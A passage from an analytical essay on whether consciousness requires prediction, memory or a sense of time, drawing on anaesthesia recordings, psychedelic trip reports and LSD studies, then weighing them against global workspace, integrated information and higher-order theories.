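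While the patients could still respond, a light dose of dexmedetomidine weakened the response to local surprises and nearly eliminated the response to global ones. After they stopped responding, only the auditory cortex still distinguished local surprises. The nap had the same effect. Nourski and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with propofol, and they suggest that losing local responses outside the auditory cortex may be a marker of loss of consciousness.

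At the light dose, people showed very little response to global surprises, but they could answer when someone called their name, so they were presumably having experiences. Experience therefore does not seem to require the brain activity that signals a break in a pattern lasting many seconds. Fully awake people may also miss the pattern when they are thinking about something else, which makes the result less surprising. Drowsy patients may have stopped keeping track of it while their brains went on predicting other things, such as the end of a sentence or the touch of a nurse's hand.

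The unresponsive patients may have had the reverse, prediction without experience, although Nourski and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been dreaming. The sleepers could have been dreaming too, since people often report dreams when woken from N2 sleep, which short naps usually reach.

### Neurons in the anaesthetised hippocampus

The boldest claim of prediction without consciousness comes from *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (Katlowitz et al., 2026), a study of seven patients under propofol who were having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. After taking out the outer part of the lobe, which exposed the hippocampus, the surgeons paused for up to 30 minutes so that researchers could insert a thin probe and record many individual neurons at once. The patients had agreed to this beforehand, and the surgeons were going to remove that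 part of the hippocampus anyway.

Some patients heard 300 tones, one to three seconds apart, of which 60 were odd, meaning the rarer of two pitches. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the rare and common tones so that a neuron that fired more for high notes would not look like a detector of odd tones. They then trained a program to tell odd tones from regular ones by the neurons' activity, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would be right half the time.

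The program was barely better than guessing. It used 150 neurons from the two patients who had completed the balanced version of the test, and its accuracy ranged from chance to 53 percent. For one patient, 53 percent would mean about 64 correct answers out of 120, and someone who guessed would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Over the whole session, the result was statistically significant for the two patients together but not for one of them when analysed alone.

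The summed electrical activity of many cells gave better results. Accuracy reached 62 percent in some frequency bands and beat chance in two of six bands in one patient and four of six in the other. The hippocampus therefore probably distinguished odd tones from regular ones, though weakly.

### Whether the neurons learned

Over about ten minutes, the program got better at picking out the odd tones and worse at telling the high tone from the low one. Katlowitz and colleagues originally called this learning and titled their paper "Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus". After the journal's referees objected, they replaced "learning" with "plasticity", a broader word for any change in how the brain responds. They also replaced "unconscious" with "anesthetized".

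The referees suggested several other explanations for the change. One was that the depth of anaesthesia might have drifted. An anaesthetist kept each patient's bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 based on brain rhythms, between 45 and 60, but the researchers had no record of how it changed during the test. They thought drift unlikely because they recorded in the middle of a long operation, under close supervision. The referees also suggested that the neurons might have adapted to the repeated tones. The researchers replied that adaptation usually happens faster, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out.

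They also trained a simulated network of neurons to tell two tones apart. Without any training on odd tones, its activity came to differ between rare and common ones. A simple circuit can therefore become sensitive to rare sounds as a by-product of learning another task, but this doesn't establish that the hippocampus works the same way, because the network received the tones already sorted into two categories.

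### Whether the neurons anticipated words

Four patients heard podcasts while researchers recorded 375 neurons. The neurons' firing varied with the words' meanings and parts of speech. It also carried information about words that the patient had not yet heard. Sameer Sheth, the neurosurgeon who led the research, says in Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* that the brain "appears to anticipate what comes next in a story".

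A simpler explanation is that neighbouring words tend to be related. Suppose a neuron fires more for words about food. When the patient hears "bread", the next few words are also likely to be about food, so the neuron's activity helps a researcher guess them even if the neuron did not predict them. Schönmann and colleagues (2025) found that such links between neighbouring words can explain apparent predictions in recordings from people listening to speech. Katlowitz and colleagues added a note that their results "do not necessarily imply active prediction".

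They also looked for signs of surprise, using the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word was given the words before it. Many neurons fired more for improbable words. The correlation between surprise and firing rate was significant in 246 of the 375 neurons, but it averaged 0.06, which means that surprise accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation. This is better evidence of prediction than the information about future words, because it compares each word with what the context made likely. But a neuron could respond to a change of topic without having predicted any particular word.

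One referee worried that the neurons might be tracking simpler features of speech. For example, if speakers tend to pause longer after nouns than after verbs, a neuron sensitive to pauses would seem to recognise nouns. The researchers responded with recordings of 356 neurons from 10 awake people, including three of the surgical patients, listening to the same podcasts. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the surgical results were due to chance. But both groups heard the same pauses, so the new recordings do not resolve the referee's worry. The neurons also responded strongly to how long words lasted, so simple features clearly affected them.

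An earlier draft implied that an unconscious brain could predict words better than a waking one, and another referee asked how that was possible. When the researchers compared anaesthetised and waking listeners one word position at a time, the difference was no longer significant for any of the next five words. They now claim that hippocampal neurons carry about as much information about coming words under propofol as they do when people are awake. If so, this activity cannot be what distinguishes a conscious brain from an unconscious one.

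These figures come from the published exchange with the referees. Nature has since published an *Author Correction* (1 September 2026), and the corrected article takes precedence where it differs from the exchange.

### Whether the patients were unconscious

These findings are evidence of prediction without experience only if the patients had no experience. According to Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words*, the patients reported no memory when asked afterwards. That is weak evidence that they had no experience, because propofol blocks memory formation at doses at which people can still sort words into living and non-living things.

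The monitor readings are somewhat better evidence. Anaesthetists usually aim for a bispectral index between 40 and 60 during surgery, and the epilepsy patients stayed within that range. But some studies of the isolated forearm technique used monitor targets at or above the top of the recommended range, and many of their patients squeezed a hand on command. The epilepsy patients were probably more deeply anaesthetised on average, but a patient with a reading of 60 might still be able to hear a podcast.

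The patients may also have been dreaming. If 60 percent of patients dream under propofol, the chance that none of the four would dream is about 3 percent. If 10 percent dream, it is about 66 percent. Both figures understate the chance that none was dreaming during the recording, because many dreams under anaesthesia seem to happen shortly before waking.

If one of the patients was dreaming about something else, her brain would have processed the podcast without her experiencing it. This would show that the brain can respond to a sentence's meaning without the sentence becoming part of experience, but not that it can do so when there is no experience at all. Someone reading a book while her brain registers an odd tone may already be processing a sound without experiencing it, unless she dimly hears the tones without attending to them.

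The findings also don't fit neatly with those of Nourski and colleagues, who found that responses to local surprises outside the auditory cortex disappeared when people became unresponsive. If that loss marks the loss of consciousness, the responses in the hippocampus would suggest that Katlowitz's patients were conscious. More likely, a probe placed among individual neurons picks up weak signals that larger electrodes miss. In that case, whether the responses are detected depends on how sensitive the equipment is, and doctors should be careful about using them to decide whether a patient is conscious.

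One referee suggested that the two sets of results could be reconciled if the hippocampus keeps recognising patterns whether or not a person is conscious, while responses in the higher auditory areas of the cortex depend more on consciousness. Experiments with propofol and sleep have found weaker responses to sound in those areas. Katlowitz and colleagues include the referee's explanation as one possibility in their discussion. They also note that all their patients received propofol, so the results may not apply to other anaesthetics, sleep or coma.

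The patients were probably not following the podcasts, and most of them may have been experiencing nothing. If so, sensory prediction is not sufficient for experience, at least if the responses to odd tones and surprising words count as prediction. This contradicts only theories on which any prediction produces experience. Seth, Friston, and Laukkonen and colleagues all require something more, such as a model of the body, a model of the consequences of one's actions, or the sharing of predictions throughout the brain. Their theories are all compatible with a few weakly predictive neurons in the hippocampus of an unconscious patient.

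### Whether experience needs sensory prediction

No drug experiment has shown that experience can continue without any sensory prediction. The closest evidence comes from volunteers on ketamine and LSD, who had vivid experiences while their mismatch negativity was smaller than usual. Their experiences did not fade in proportion to this response, so its size is a poor guide to how much someone is experiencing. But their brains still distinguished odd tones from regular ones.

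A patient who had no mismatch negativity but was clearly having an experience would be more interesting, but she would not settle the question, because her brain might still be making other predictions. Experimenters would have to test for predictions in several senses and about the body at the same time, and they would still miss any that electrodes cannot detect.

There is stronger evidence that experience doesn't require predictions about longer patterns. Lightly sedated people still answered questions after their response to global surprises had almost gone, and awake people who don't notice the pattern also lack that response. These people can have experiences without registering that a particular pattern has changed. They may still need some expectations about the next few seconds, because listening to a question and answering it requires such expectations.

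## Whether past and future disappear at high psychedelic doses

The experiments with tones and vowels concern what the brain expects over the next few seconds, whereas thinking about one's own life covers days and years. Some people report that a high dose of a psychedelic stops such thinking entirely while vivid experience continues. If they are right, consciousness does not need a self that extends through time.

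### What people describe

*Selfless Memories* (Millière and Newen, 2022) quotes a person who took psilocybin and, at the peak, had lost all memories, no longer knew what a human was and had no idea that anything had come before. "There was no 'time'," wrote the person, who also described being a blank slate in a dark void. "Just 'now'." Another person, who took 5-MeO-DMT, described being only a perceiver, stuck in split seconds that were eternity. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) quotes similar reports from an online survey. One person had forgotten "that I was a male, a human, a being on Earth", and only sensations and visions remained.

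These people come close to describing awareness without content, but most of them mention something they were still aware of, such as a dark void. Another 5-MeO-DMT user saw nothing, not even blackness, but felt infinite bliss.

The largest collection of such accounts is in Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*. They analysed 411 written reports of 5-MeO-DMT experiences, almost all from Erowid, a website where people post anonymous accounts of drug use. In 223 of them (54 percent), they found some form of ego dissolution. They then sorted the changes by type, and one report could fall under several headings:

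| What the person described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Losing nearly all sense of self | 17% |
| Losing one's place in space or time | 16% |
| A stronger or expanded sense of self | 13% |
| Losing ownership or control of the body | 9% |
| Losing thoughts about oneself, including who one is | 6% |
| Losing ownership or control of one's thoughts | 2% |

These figures show what people chose to write about, not how often the changes occur. Nobody asked the writers whether they could still think about next week. In addition, 100 of the reports involved other drugs, and in 13 the writer may have confused 5-MeO-DMT with DMT. Counts also depend on the method. In *Looking for the Self*, Millière (2017) used a computer program to find themes in Erowid reports on seven kinds of drug and estimated that about 7 percent described ego dissolution.

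In 13 percent of the 5-MeO-DMT reports, people had lost or confused their place in time. Some did not know where they were relative to the past and future, some felt time stop, some felt outside time, and some lost all awareness of it. These experiences differ, since someone for whom time has stopped may still remember that it used to move. *This is your brain on death* (Michael, Luke and Robinson, 2023) reports an interview with a man who, 22 months after taking 5-MeO-DMT, recalled seeing causes, effects and unrealised possibilities all at once, which is close to the opposite of losing the future. After so long, his account is weak evidence of what he experienced, but it suggests that people who describe being "beyond time" have not necessarily lost their sense of the future.

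The same three researchers collected fresher accounts of DMT for *An encounter with the self* (2023). They watched experienced users inhale 40 to 75 mg, usually at home, and began each interview as soon as the person felt nearly normal again. In 15 of the 36 interviews, people described losing some memory during the experience. Some forgot they were taking part in a study, and others forgot who they were. In five, people said they had kept their sense of self, including a man who always knew who he was and that he was on DMT. The researchers left out sessions from which the person remembered nothing, so the interviews cannot show how often the drug also blocks memory of the experience.

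### Not thinking about one's life, and being unable to

Millière and colleagues distinguish two ways in which past and future can drop out of a person's awareness. She may stop thinking about them for a while, as a skilled meditator does, or a jazz musician absorbed in a solo. If someone interrupted the musician to ask what she was doing tomorrow, she could answer. Or she may lose access to what she knows about herself, so that the question would mean nothing to her. They call this loss of access a reversible form of amnesia, and think that psychedelics can cause either state, whereas meditation seems to cause only the lapse in thinking.

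The loss of access ranges from forgetting what one did yesterday, to forgetting one's name, to, at the extreme, forgetting that one is human. Millière and colleagues suggest a mechanism involving the retrosplenial cortex, a region at the back of the brain that may link the hippocampus with areas used for remembering one's own life. Damage there can cause people to lose old memories. Under LSD, volunteers whose retrosplenial cortex became less coupled with a region next to the hippocampus tended to report more ego dissolution. But this is a correlation, and the comparison did not test recall.

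Most accounts do not show whether people lost access to the past and future or only stopped thinking about them, since either could lead someone to say "There was only now." The survey answers about forgetting what a human is are better evidence of lost access, because a meditator who has stopped thinking about humans has not forgotten what they are. Even so, the respondents might still have had the knowledge and not tried to recall it.

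Losing access to the past also doesn't necessarily remove a person's sense of the future. One of the DMT users whom Michael and colleagues interviewed had forgotten taking the drug and did not know whether anything was real. Yet he remembered wondering, "Is this going to end? When is it going to end?" Someone who asks this can still conceive of a later time, though he can't make plans for it.

### Counting thoughts about past and future under LSD

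Researchers have measured thoughts about the past and future at a moderate dose. For *Decreased mental time travel to the past correlates with default-mode network disintegration* (2016), Speth, Speth and colleagues gave 20 volunteers who had used psychedelics before an injection of 75 micrograms of LSD and a placebo, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner with their eyes closed and no task. About two and a half hours after the injection, an interviewer asked what it had been like in the scanner, whether they had daydreamed, whether it had been dreamlike, and whether they had had any personal thoughts or feelings.

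Six judges then read the transcripts without being told who had taken what. They looked for mental acts such as remembering, wondering or planning, and noted whether each concerned the past, the present or the future. For example, wondering what to have for dinner counted as thinking about the future. The researchers averaged the six judges' counts for the 19 volunteers who had given both reports.

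| Average per report | Placebo | LSD |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about the past | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Thoughts about the present | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Thoughts about the future | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Length in words | 156 | 252 |

Thoughts about the past nearly vanished. This comparison was planned in advance, and a difference so large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But a test of past, present and future together was not statistically significant, so the result needs repeating.

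Speth and colleagues conclude that LSD selectively reduces thoughts about the past, since a general disturbance of thinking should also have reduced thoughts about the future. Their figures are too imprecise to support this, because they are compatible with anything from about 0.7 fewer thoughts about the future per report to 0.4 more. The LSD reports were also longer, so volunteers on LSD mentioned the future about half as often per word. The study clearly shows only that some of them still thought about the future, such as one who imagined going to a psychedelic festival.

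The interviews may also be an unreliable record of what the volunteers thought during their hour in the scanner, because the volunteers were still on LSD when they answered. After such an intense experience, they may not have mentioned ordinary thoughts, such as thoughts about work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate LSD's effect on the volunteers' thoughts in the scanner from its effect on how they described those thoughts.

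They predicted that thoughts about the past would fall most in people who lost the most coherence in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is especially active when people daydream, remember or plan. The correlation was in the predicted direction, but the sample was only 15 people and the result just missed statistical significance. *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (2024) gives firmer evidence that psychedelics disrupt the network. After 25 mg of psilocybin, connections between brain regions changed most in the default mode network, and the size of a volunteer's brain changes was strongly linked to the strength of the experience. But a stronger experience does not necessarily involve fewer thoughts about one's life.

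### Reliving the past

Early LSD therapists would have found these results strange, because their patients seemed to recover the past. In a 1954 paper by Ronald Sandison and colleagues, a patient described seeing their late father standing a few yards away in the sunshine with his fishing rod. Sandison considered reliving childhood one of the three main types of LSD experience. Recent patients describe such scenes too, and people in one study often recalled painful events from their lives during ayahuasca ceremonies.

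The review *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* finds no evidence that people on psychedelics recall their lives more accurately or gain access to lost memories. In a small experiment, psilocybin made happy memories more vivid and emotional when researchers prompted people to recall them. LSD had a similar effect on imagined scenes, so the drugs may heighten mental imagery in general. People have also "relived" their births and past lives, which can't be real memories.

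The review suggests that dose explains part of the conflict, since lower doses may favour reliving the past and higher ones ego dissolution. But the 75 micrograms that Speth's volunteers received is within the range that therapists used to bring back memories. The situation probably matters more. Speth and colleagues point out that patients in therapy are there to deal with their past, and that the prompted volunteers were told to remember. Their own volunteers' minds were left to wander, normally to trivial things such as something that had happened at work the day before. LSD could stop these everyday memories while leaving people able to remember a dead father when something brings him to mind.

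Reliving also differs somewhat from mental time travel. When a sober woman remembers her tenth birthday, she knows that it is over and that she is an adult looking back. Early researchers compared the strongest LSD experiences to becoming a child again. Someone in that state may experience a detailed scene from the past without sensing that it is past, so vivid reliving and a lost sense of time could occur together.

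### Whether any self remains

Philosophers have mostly debated the self rather than time, because many of them hold that every conscious state includes some form of self-consciousness. Chris Letheby thinks that 5-MeO-DMT reports refute this claim, and Raphaël Millière long thought so too. In 2020 Millière argued that six forms of self-consciousness can all disappear together: thinking of oneself as oneself, feeling located somewhere, feeling that one's body is one's own, feeling in control of it, feeling that one's thoughts are one's own, and feeling in control of them.

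Both men cite the writer Michael Pollan, who described his "I" as blown to confetti on 5-MeO-DMT. He wrote that every sign that he existed had gone, yet he remained conscious.

Day and Zahavi agree that all six forms can disappear, but they think something remains. A person's headache is present to her in a way that it is to nobody else, and philosophers call this feature "for-me-ness". Day and Zahavi consider it the most basic form of self-consciousness and think that no experience can lack it. They argue that people in the most extreme reports keep only for-me-ness. They compare this state to waking up in a dark room, unable to move and with total amnesia.

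They have several reasons for not taking the reports literally:

- The writers almost never explain what they mean by "self" or "ego". Pollan does, and he means an inner neurotic that is good at getting liked and getting ahead. Losing that is much less than losing all self-consciousness.
- Many writers say that they can't describe, understand or even properly remember what happened.
- Pollan's terror survived the loss of his "I", and it is hard to see how he could be terrified if the experience mattered to nobody.
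- Some people avoid the word "I" when they describe the experience. They may have been aware of themselves without being able to tell who they were.

The point about Pollan's language is good and weakens the most quoted piece of evidence. Day and Zahavi also cite a clinical study of 5-MeO-DMT in which most people kept some sense of self even at high doses. Their own count is less persuasive. The 69 reports they list under "radically minimal self-consciousness" are the ones that might describe a complete loss of self. The label is their interpretation of those reports, so the 17 percent figure can't support it. Zahavi has defended this view of consciousness since the 1990s, and no one who disagreed with it checked the sorting.

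A more serious problem is that two of their arguments conflict. They accept that a single unambiguous report of a selfless state would refute the view that consciousness always involves self-consciousness. But they also hold that every experience has for-me-ness by definition. If so, no report could count against that claim, and they did not need to collect 411 reports to test it.

Millière has moved towards his critics. In 2017 he wrote that ego dissolution challenges theories on which consciousness always involves self-awareness. In 2020 he still denied that self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness, but allowed that states without a self might keep for-me-ness. His *Constitutive Self-Consciousness* (2025) separates consciousness of oneself from consciousness of one's experience. According to Day and Zahavi, he now accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness but would rather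 not call this self-consciousness. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about terminology. His 2017 paper uses "minimal self" to mean the feeling of being a body in a place, which the drugs can remove, while Zahavi uses it to mean for-me-ness, which he thinks nothing can remove. Letheby disagrees about more than terminology, because he denies that every experience has for-me-ness.

Neither side claims that a person at the peak has a sense of past or future. The self that Day and Zahavi defend has no name and no location in time. If they are right, the reports may still show consciousness without any sense of having a life, but not consciousness without a self.

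Pollan's report is a poor example even of that, because he remembered thinking, "Is this what death feels like?" Panic can occur without any thought of the future, but terror usually concerns what is about to happen, and someone who wonders whether he is dying has some notion of an end.

### Remembering a state without a self

Reports of such a state are also puzzling. Metzinger argued in 2003 that a person who says "I remember an experience in which I was not there" contradicts herself. To remember the experience as hers, it seems, she must have been aware of herself at the time. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti made a similar argument some 1,400 years ago. If the argument is sound, nobody can accurately recall a selfless state as their own.

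Millière and Newen reply that the argument relies on an outdated picture of memory as a recording. On most current theories, the brain stores only the gist of an event. When a person later recalls the event, the brain uses general knowledge to fill in the gist and build the full scene that she describes. During recall, the brain can also add the information that the event happened to her.

A person can remember an event without feeling that the memory is their own, and can have that feeling without remembering the event. A patient known as R.B. could recall events from before his head injury in detail, including his own part in them, but they felt like someone else's memories. Conversely, many people may feel that they remember events from early childhood, such as their first steps, when they have only heard their parents tell the story. So the feeling that a memory is one's own does not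 simply copy something in the original experience.

The psilocybin user who reported forgetting what a human is also remembered the ego going piece by piece and later returning, along with concepts such as time and geometry. Because the void came between two periods that the person clearly lived through, it is easy to work out afterwards, from its position, whose void it was. Similarly, a person could place an experience between the onset and the return even if it contained no sense of before and after.

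This answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that the reports are accurate. Millière and Newen claim only that if selfless states occur, people could remember them correctly. Their reply also raises a problem, because if the brain can add a self to a memory that had none, it might also drop details that were there. Fleeting expectations of the next moment would be easy to lose, and the experience might then seem timeless in memory even if it had not been at the time.

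### What timelessness shows about prediction

If the psilocybin user's memory is accurate and there really was only "now", then the person experienced no future. That would count against any theory that requires a conscious creature to be aware of its future, and against the idea that consciousness requires a life story.

If past and future disappear from experience at high psychedelic doses, that does not show that the brain has stopped predicting or planning, since both can go on without entering experience. Friston's 2018 proposal may therefore still hold.

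Short-range prediction seems to have continued in some people. A woman on DMT heard the researcher ask how intense the experience was, and found it hilarious that she could barely understand the question. To understand it, she had to follow the sentence to its end, as a surgical patient does when obeying a command. The man who wondered when it would end remarked that he still had his language. Both had lost a great deal, but their brains were still linking one moment to the next. People who describe the most extreme states usually do nothing at the peak that would show an observer whether this linking continued.

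The reports fit the idea that psychedelics make long-range beliefs unstable, so that the brain's temporal depth shrinks from years towards seconds, but they do not show that it shrinks to nothing. They also do not clearly support Bellingrath's suggestion that the felt present contracts when the brain stops simulating its next actions. "Just now" might describe a very narrow present, or an ordinary one with no past or future around it. "Eternity" sounds like a judgement about duration, which Bellingrath treats separately.

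None of these studies tested future thinking directly during a high dose, for example by asking people to picture the next day, or to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, while time seemed to have stopped. Speth and colleagues counted what people happened to mention after a moderate dose. Michael and colleagues asked DMT users about the experience once it was nearly over, and Day and Zahavi worked from accounts posted online.

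K.C. therefore remains better evidence than any of the trip reports that consciousness does not require imagining one's future, because Tulving could question him while he was impaired. But K.C. still knew what a human being was and that days follow one another. If the psychedelic accounts are accurate, people can lose even that knowledge for a few minutes and still have experiences.

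## What ketamine and psychedelics imply for workspace and integrated information theories

Under both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, a person can be conscious without forming lasting memories or thinking about the future. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of whatever information the brain sends to many of its systems at once. According to integrated information theory, which Koch and Tononi defend, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, regardless of how the system uses the result. The theories differ on whether a person is conscious when their brain can no longer send information to many systems at once.

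### Information on a stage

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He compared the mind to a theatre whose audience is the brain's many unconscious processes, which work at the same time. One recognises voices, for example, while another controls the legs. These processes compete to put their information on the stage. The winning information reaches the whole audience, including the processes that store memories, make plans and produce speech, and the person is conscious of it. The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) turned this comparison into a mathematical model in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*.

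Information that never reaches the stage can still guide behaviour. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see, yet they can walk around obstacles, an ability researchers call blindsight. On the Blums' account, the visual information goes straight to the process that controls the legs, without a broadcast.

Suppose that a patient on midazolam tells a nurse that her arm is cold and later forgets saying so. The information about her arm reached the systems for speech, so her brain broadcast it. It presumably also reached the hippocampus, which failed to keep it. A radio programme goes out as usual even if one listener's tape recorder is broken, so on this theory the patient was conscious of the cold. The same reasoning gives these answers for other impairments:

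| What the drug prevents | Can the broadcast continue? | Conscious, on this theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the event for later | Yes | Yes |
| Moving and speaking | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking about the future | Yes, because plans are only one kind of information on the stage | Yes |
| Holding information even for an instant | No | No |
| Sending information beyond the area that processes it | No | No |

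How long the workspace has to hold something depends on the version of the theory. Baars identified the workspace with working memory, and the critical summary in *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes it as a store that lasts for seconds. In the Blums' model, a new competition takes place at every tick of a clock, and each winner needs to stay only long enough to be broadcast. A person who lost every word as soon as she heard it could therefore be conscious on their version, but probably not on Baars's. If researchers found someone who had experiences without working memory, that would be evidence against Baars's version only.

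### Whether anything has to use the information

Suppose a drug disables a patient's memory, speech and planning, while signals from a wound still spread through her brain. Under workspace theories, she may be conscious of the pain if "broadcast" only requires other systems to receive the information, but not if they must also act on it. The Blums define awareness as reception, which seems the better reading, since people walking down a street see many things they never act on, mention or remember.

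Many summaries of the theory say instead that the information must be *available* for memory, report and planning. This works well for a healthy person who could have mentioned a red car but didn't. It is unclear what "available" means for the patient, because information is hardly available to a system that a drug has switched off. A defender could say that only some of the receiving systems need to work, but there is no agreed minimum number.

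Another way to defend workspace theory is to narrow what it explains. *Illuminating consciousness* classes the modern version, global neuronal workspace theory, as mainly a theory of access, meaning how information becomes available for report. On that reading, experience without any broadcast would not refute the theory, because it was never meant to explain why there is any experience. But then an anaesthetist can't use the theory to determine whether a silent patient feels anything.

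### Ketamine dreams and the front of the brain

A ketamine dream is easy to describe in workspace terms. In the Blums' model, a sleep process blocks input from the senses and signals to the limbs. During dreamless sleep it also fills the stage with an empty message, so the machine is barely conscious or not conscious. As the need for sleep falls, other processes can put invented scenes on the stage and respond to them while sensory input stays blocked. Ketamine might have a similar effect by a different mechanism.

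It is less clear that the brain can broadcast information on ketamine. In the version of workspace theory developed by neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, key regions at the front of the brain send sensory information across the whole brain (New York Times, 2025). Chauhan and Khan conclude that ketamine disrupts the integration of brain networks without suppressing the cortex as a whole, and that the influence of brain regions on one another changes as people stop responding. If this disruption stopped the frontal broadcast during a vivid dream, that would be strong evidence against Dehaene's version.

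Martial and Gosseries suggest in *Unresponsive but Not Necessarily Unconscious* that experiences such as dreams may depend on connections within the back of the cortex. This would count against a frontal workspace, but Koch and Tononi, who defend integrated information theory, co-wrote the paper cited for it. The ketamine experiments also don't show that the workspace had stopped broadcasting when people were dreaming. According to Chauhan and Khan, the brain alternates between slow waves and bursts of fast activity after a rapid injection of ketamine, so researchers would need to know which was happening during the dream.

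Dehaene and his colleagues have treated late brain responses such as the P3b as a sign of broadcasting. Ketamine shrinks these responses in people who are awake, and a light dose of dexmedetomidine nearly abolished the response to global surprises in patients who could still answer to their names. These findings are weaker evidence against workspace theory than they seem, because a missing response to a break in a pattern of vowels suggests only that the brain did not broadcast the break. It may still have broadcast the sound of the patient's name. To test the theory, experimenters would have to track the information the person was experiencing.

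### Higher in some ways and lower in others

In 2018 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Olivia Carter raised a different problem for both theories. Clinicians often place states of consciousness on one scale, from coma at the bottom to alert wakefulness at the top. Bayne and Carter argue that psychedelic states have no place on it. *Altered consciousness isn't higher consciousness* (Farrow, 2018) explains that the drugs make perception richer, with more vibrant colours for example, but impair attention and critical thinking, including the ability to understand proverbs. They also produce changes, such as a feeling of oneness, that don't clearly move a person up or down the scale. Bayne says that both theories rely on a single scale and so "face significant problems".

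In the interview *The Dimensions of Consciousness* (Carter and Preller, 2020), Carter says that some readers were angry because they took the paper to mean that psychedelics lower consciousness. She thinks "higher or lower?" is the wrong question. She also doubts that any state could be higher in every respect, since richer perception may make it harder to concentrate.

In *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, the philosophers Fortier-Davy and Millière agree that one scale is not enough but find a gap in the argument for that view. If perception and thinking can be compared, it should be possible to combine them into an overall score, just as someone who is much happier and healthier but finds slightly less meaning in life is still better off overall. If they cannot be compared, like a person's wealth and blood pressure, then even a state that was higher on both would not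 be a higher state of consciousness.

Bayne and Carter reasonably reply that some pairs of conscious states could be ranked while others can't. Similarly, a student who beats another in every subject is the better student, even if nobody can say how to weigh music against mathematics. If each is better in some subjects, there may be no answer to which is better overall.

Fortier-Davy and Millière also deny that there is a single psychedelic state that could be placed on a scale. By their account, low doses of LSD, up to about 75 micrograms, make the world seem strange without distorting it. Medium doses make real objects change shape, and doses above about 150 micrograms can make people see things that aren't there. One person who took about 500 micrograms could barely see. Perception can therefore be richer at one dose and poorer at another.

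How much this matters depends on what a theory needs a scale for. Workspace theory is about which information a person is conscious of, so it does not have to rank whole states of consciousness. For example, a brain can broadcast vivid colours and poor reasoning at the same time.

### The Blums' reply

The Blums agree with Bayne and Carter that psychedelics and meditation produce different states rather than higher or lower levels. They deny that workspace theories are too simple to explain such states, and they describe how their machine could lose its sense of self:

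1. A meditation process puts its message on the stage again and again.
2. Each broadcast leads the other processes to make weaker bids for the stage.
3. These processes also pay less attention to messages that they send one another directly.
4. One of them keeps a model of the world that marks what belongs to the self and what doesn't. Once the others stop taking in its messages, the boundary between self and world fades, while the broadcast continues.

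Some studies link ego dissolution on psilocybin to weaker connections between brain regions. In one model, a workspace can keep working without a sense of self, so ego dissolution alone doesn't refute workspace theory. Weaker connections could also explain reports of "only now", since memories and plans might stop reaching the workspace.

But the Blums designed this explanation for meditation, in which one message crowds out the rest. It fits a state of nearly empty awareness better than it fits an LSD trip full of images, and it doesn't explain why colours become more vivid.

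Their version of the theory also requires more than broadcasting. They attribute the machine's "feeling of consciousness" partly to repeated cycles of prediction, feedback and learning, and partly to its model of the world. A drug that stopped prediction altogether would therefore remove the feeling, even if broadcasts continued.

### Causes rather than uses

*Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* explains cause-effect information, a basic quantity in integrated information theory that measures how much a system's present state limits its possible past and future states.

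Suppose two cells copy each other at every step, and the first is now on and the second off. One step ago the first must have been off and the second on, and the same will be true one step from now. Two cells have four possible combinations, and the present state leaves only one of them in each direction, which is 2 bits of information. If the cells switched on and off at random, the present state would rule out nothing and provide zero bits. The copying cells' information is also integrated, because it disappears if someone cuts the connections and lets each cell behave randomly.

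This pair of cells doesn't remember or expect anything in the everyday sense. Under integrated information theory, a person can therefore be conscious even if no system in her brain could use the information to speak, plan or form a lasting memory. But a brain whose present state bore no trace of its previous one would have no cause-effect information about the past, so the theory still rules out experience in a system that retains nothing.

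### What preserved complexity supports

The perturbational complexity index stayed near its waking level in the volunteers who dreamt on ketamine. Tononi's integrated information theory inspired the index and would predict this result if those volunteers were conscious. Workspace theory would predict it too, because a magnetic pulse that sets off widespread and varied activity has reached many specialised areas, which is roughly what a broadcast requires. The result counts against a theory that ties experience to responsiveness, but it doesn't favour integrated information theory or workspace theory over the other.

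The index also differs from Φ, integrated information theory's own measure of consciousness. Calculating Φ requires finding the division of the system that destroys the least information. There are about 35 trillion ways to split just 46 brain regions into two groups, and the theory applies to a far finer level of detail.

Other drug research uses a simpler measure, the diversity of the brain's spontaneous signals. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* reports that low doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin raise this diversity above that of wakeful rest. It presents this as support for integrated information theory and other theories that link consciousness to complexity. It also concludes that the scale of consciousness extends above normal wakefulness, which Bayne and Carter reject.

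Signal diversity is a poor stand-in for integrated information (Φ), because independent parts, like the sensors in Koch and Tononi's camera, can also produce very varied signals. Gallimore (2015) applied Tononi's theory to psychedelics and proposed that they make the brain more flexible but reduce its cause-effect information, because each state constrains the next less. Since cause-effect information is one ingredient of Φ, people on LSD could have more diverse signals than sober people but a lower Φ.

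Gallimore's approach also partly answers Bayne and Carter. In integrated information theory, the pattern of causes and effects determines what an experience is like, so two states could have the same Φ and feel completely different. But because Φ is a single number, the theory implies that any two states, including an LSD trip and ordinary wakefulness, can be ranked by their amount of consciousness.

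### Representing oneself as having an experience

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in it. A pain, for example, is conscious when her brain also represents that she is in pain. This requires neither lasting memory nor foresight. A surgical patient who squeezes twice to signal pain seems to have such a representation, though it may vanish within seconds.

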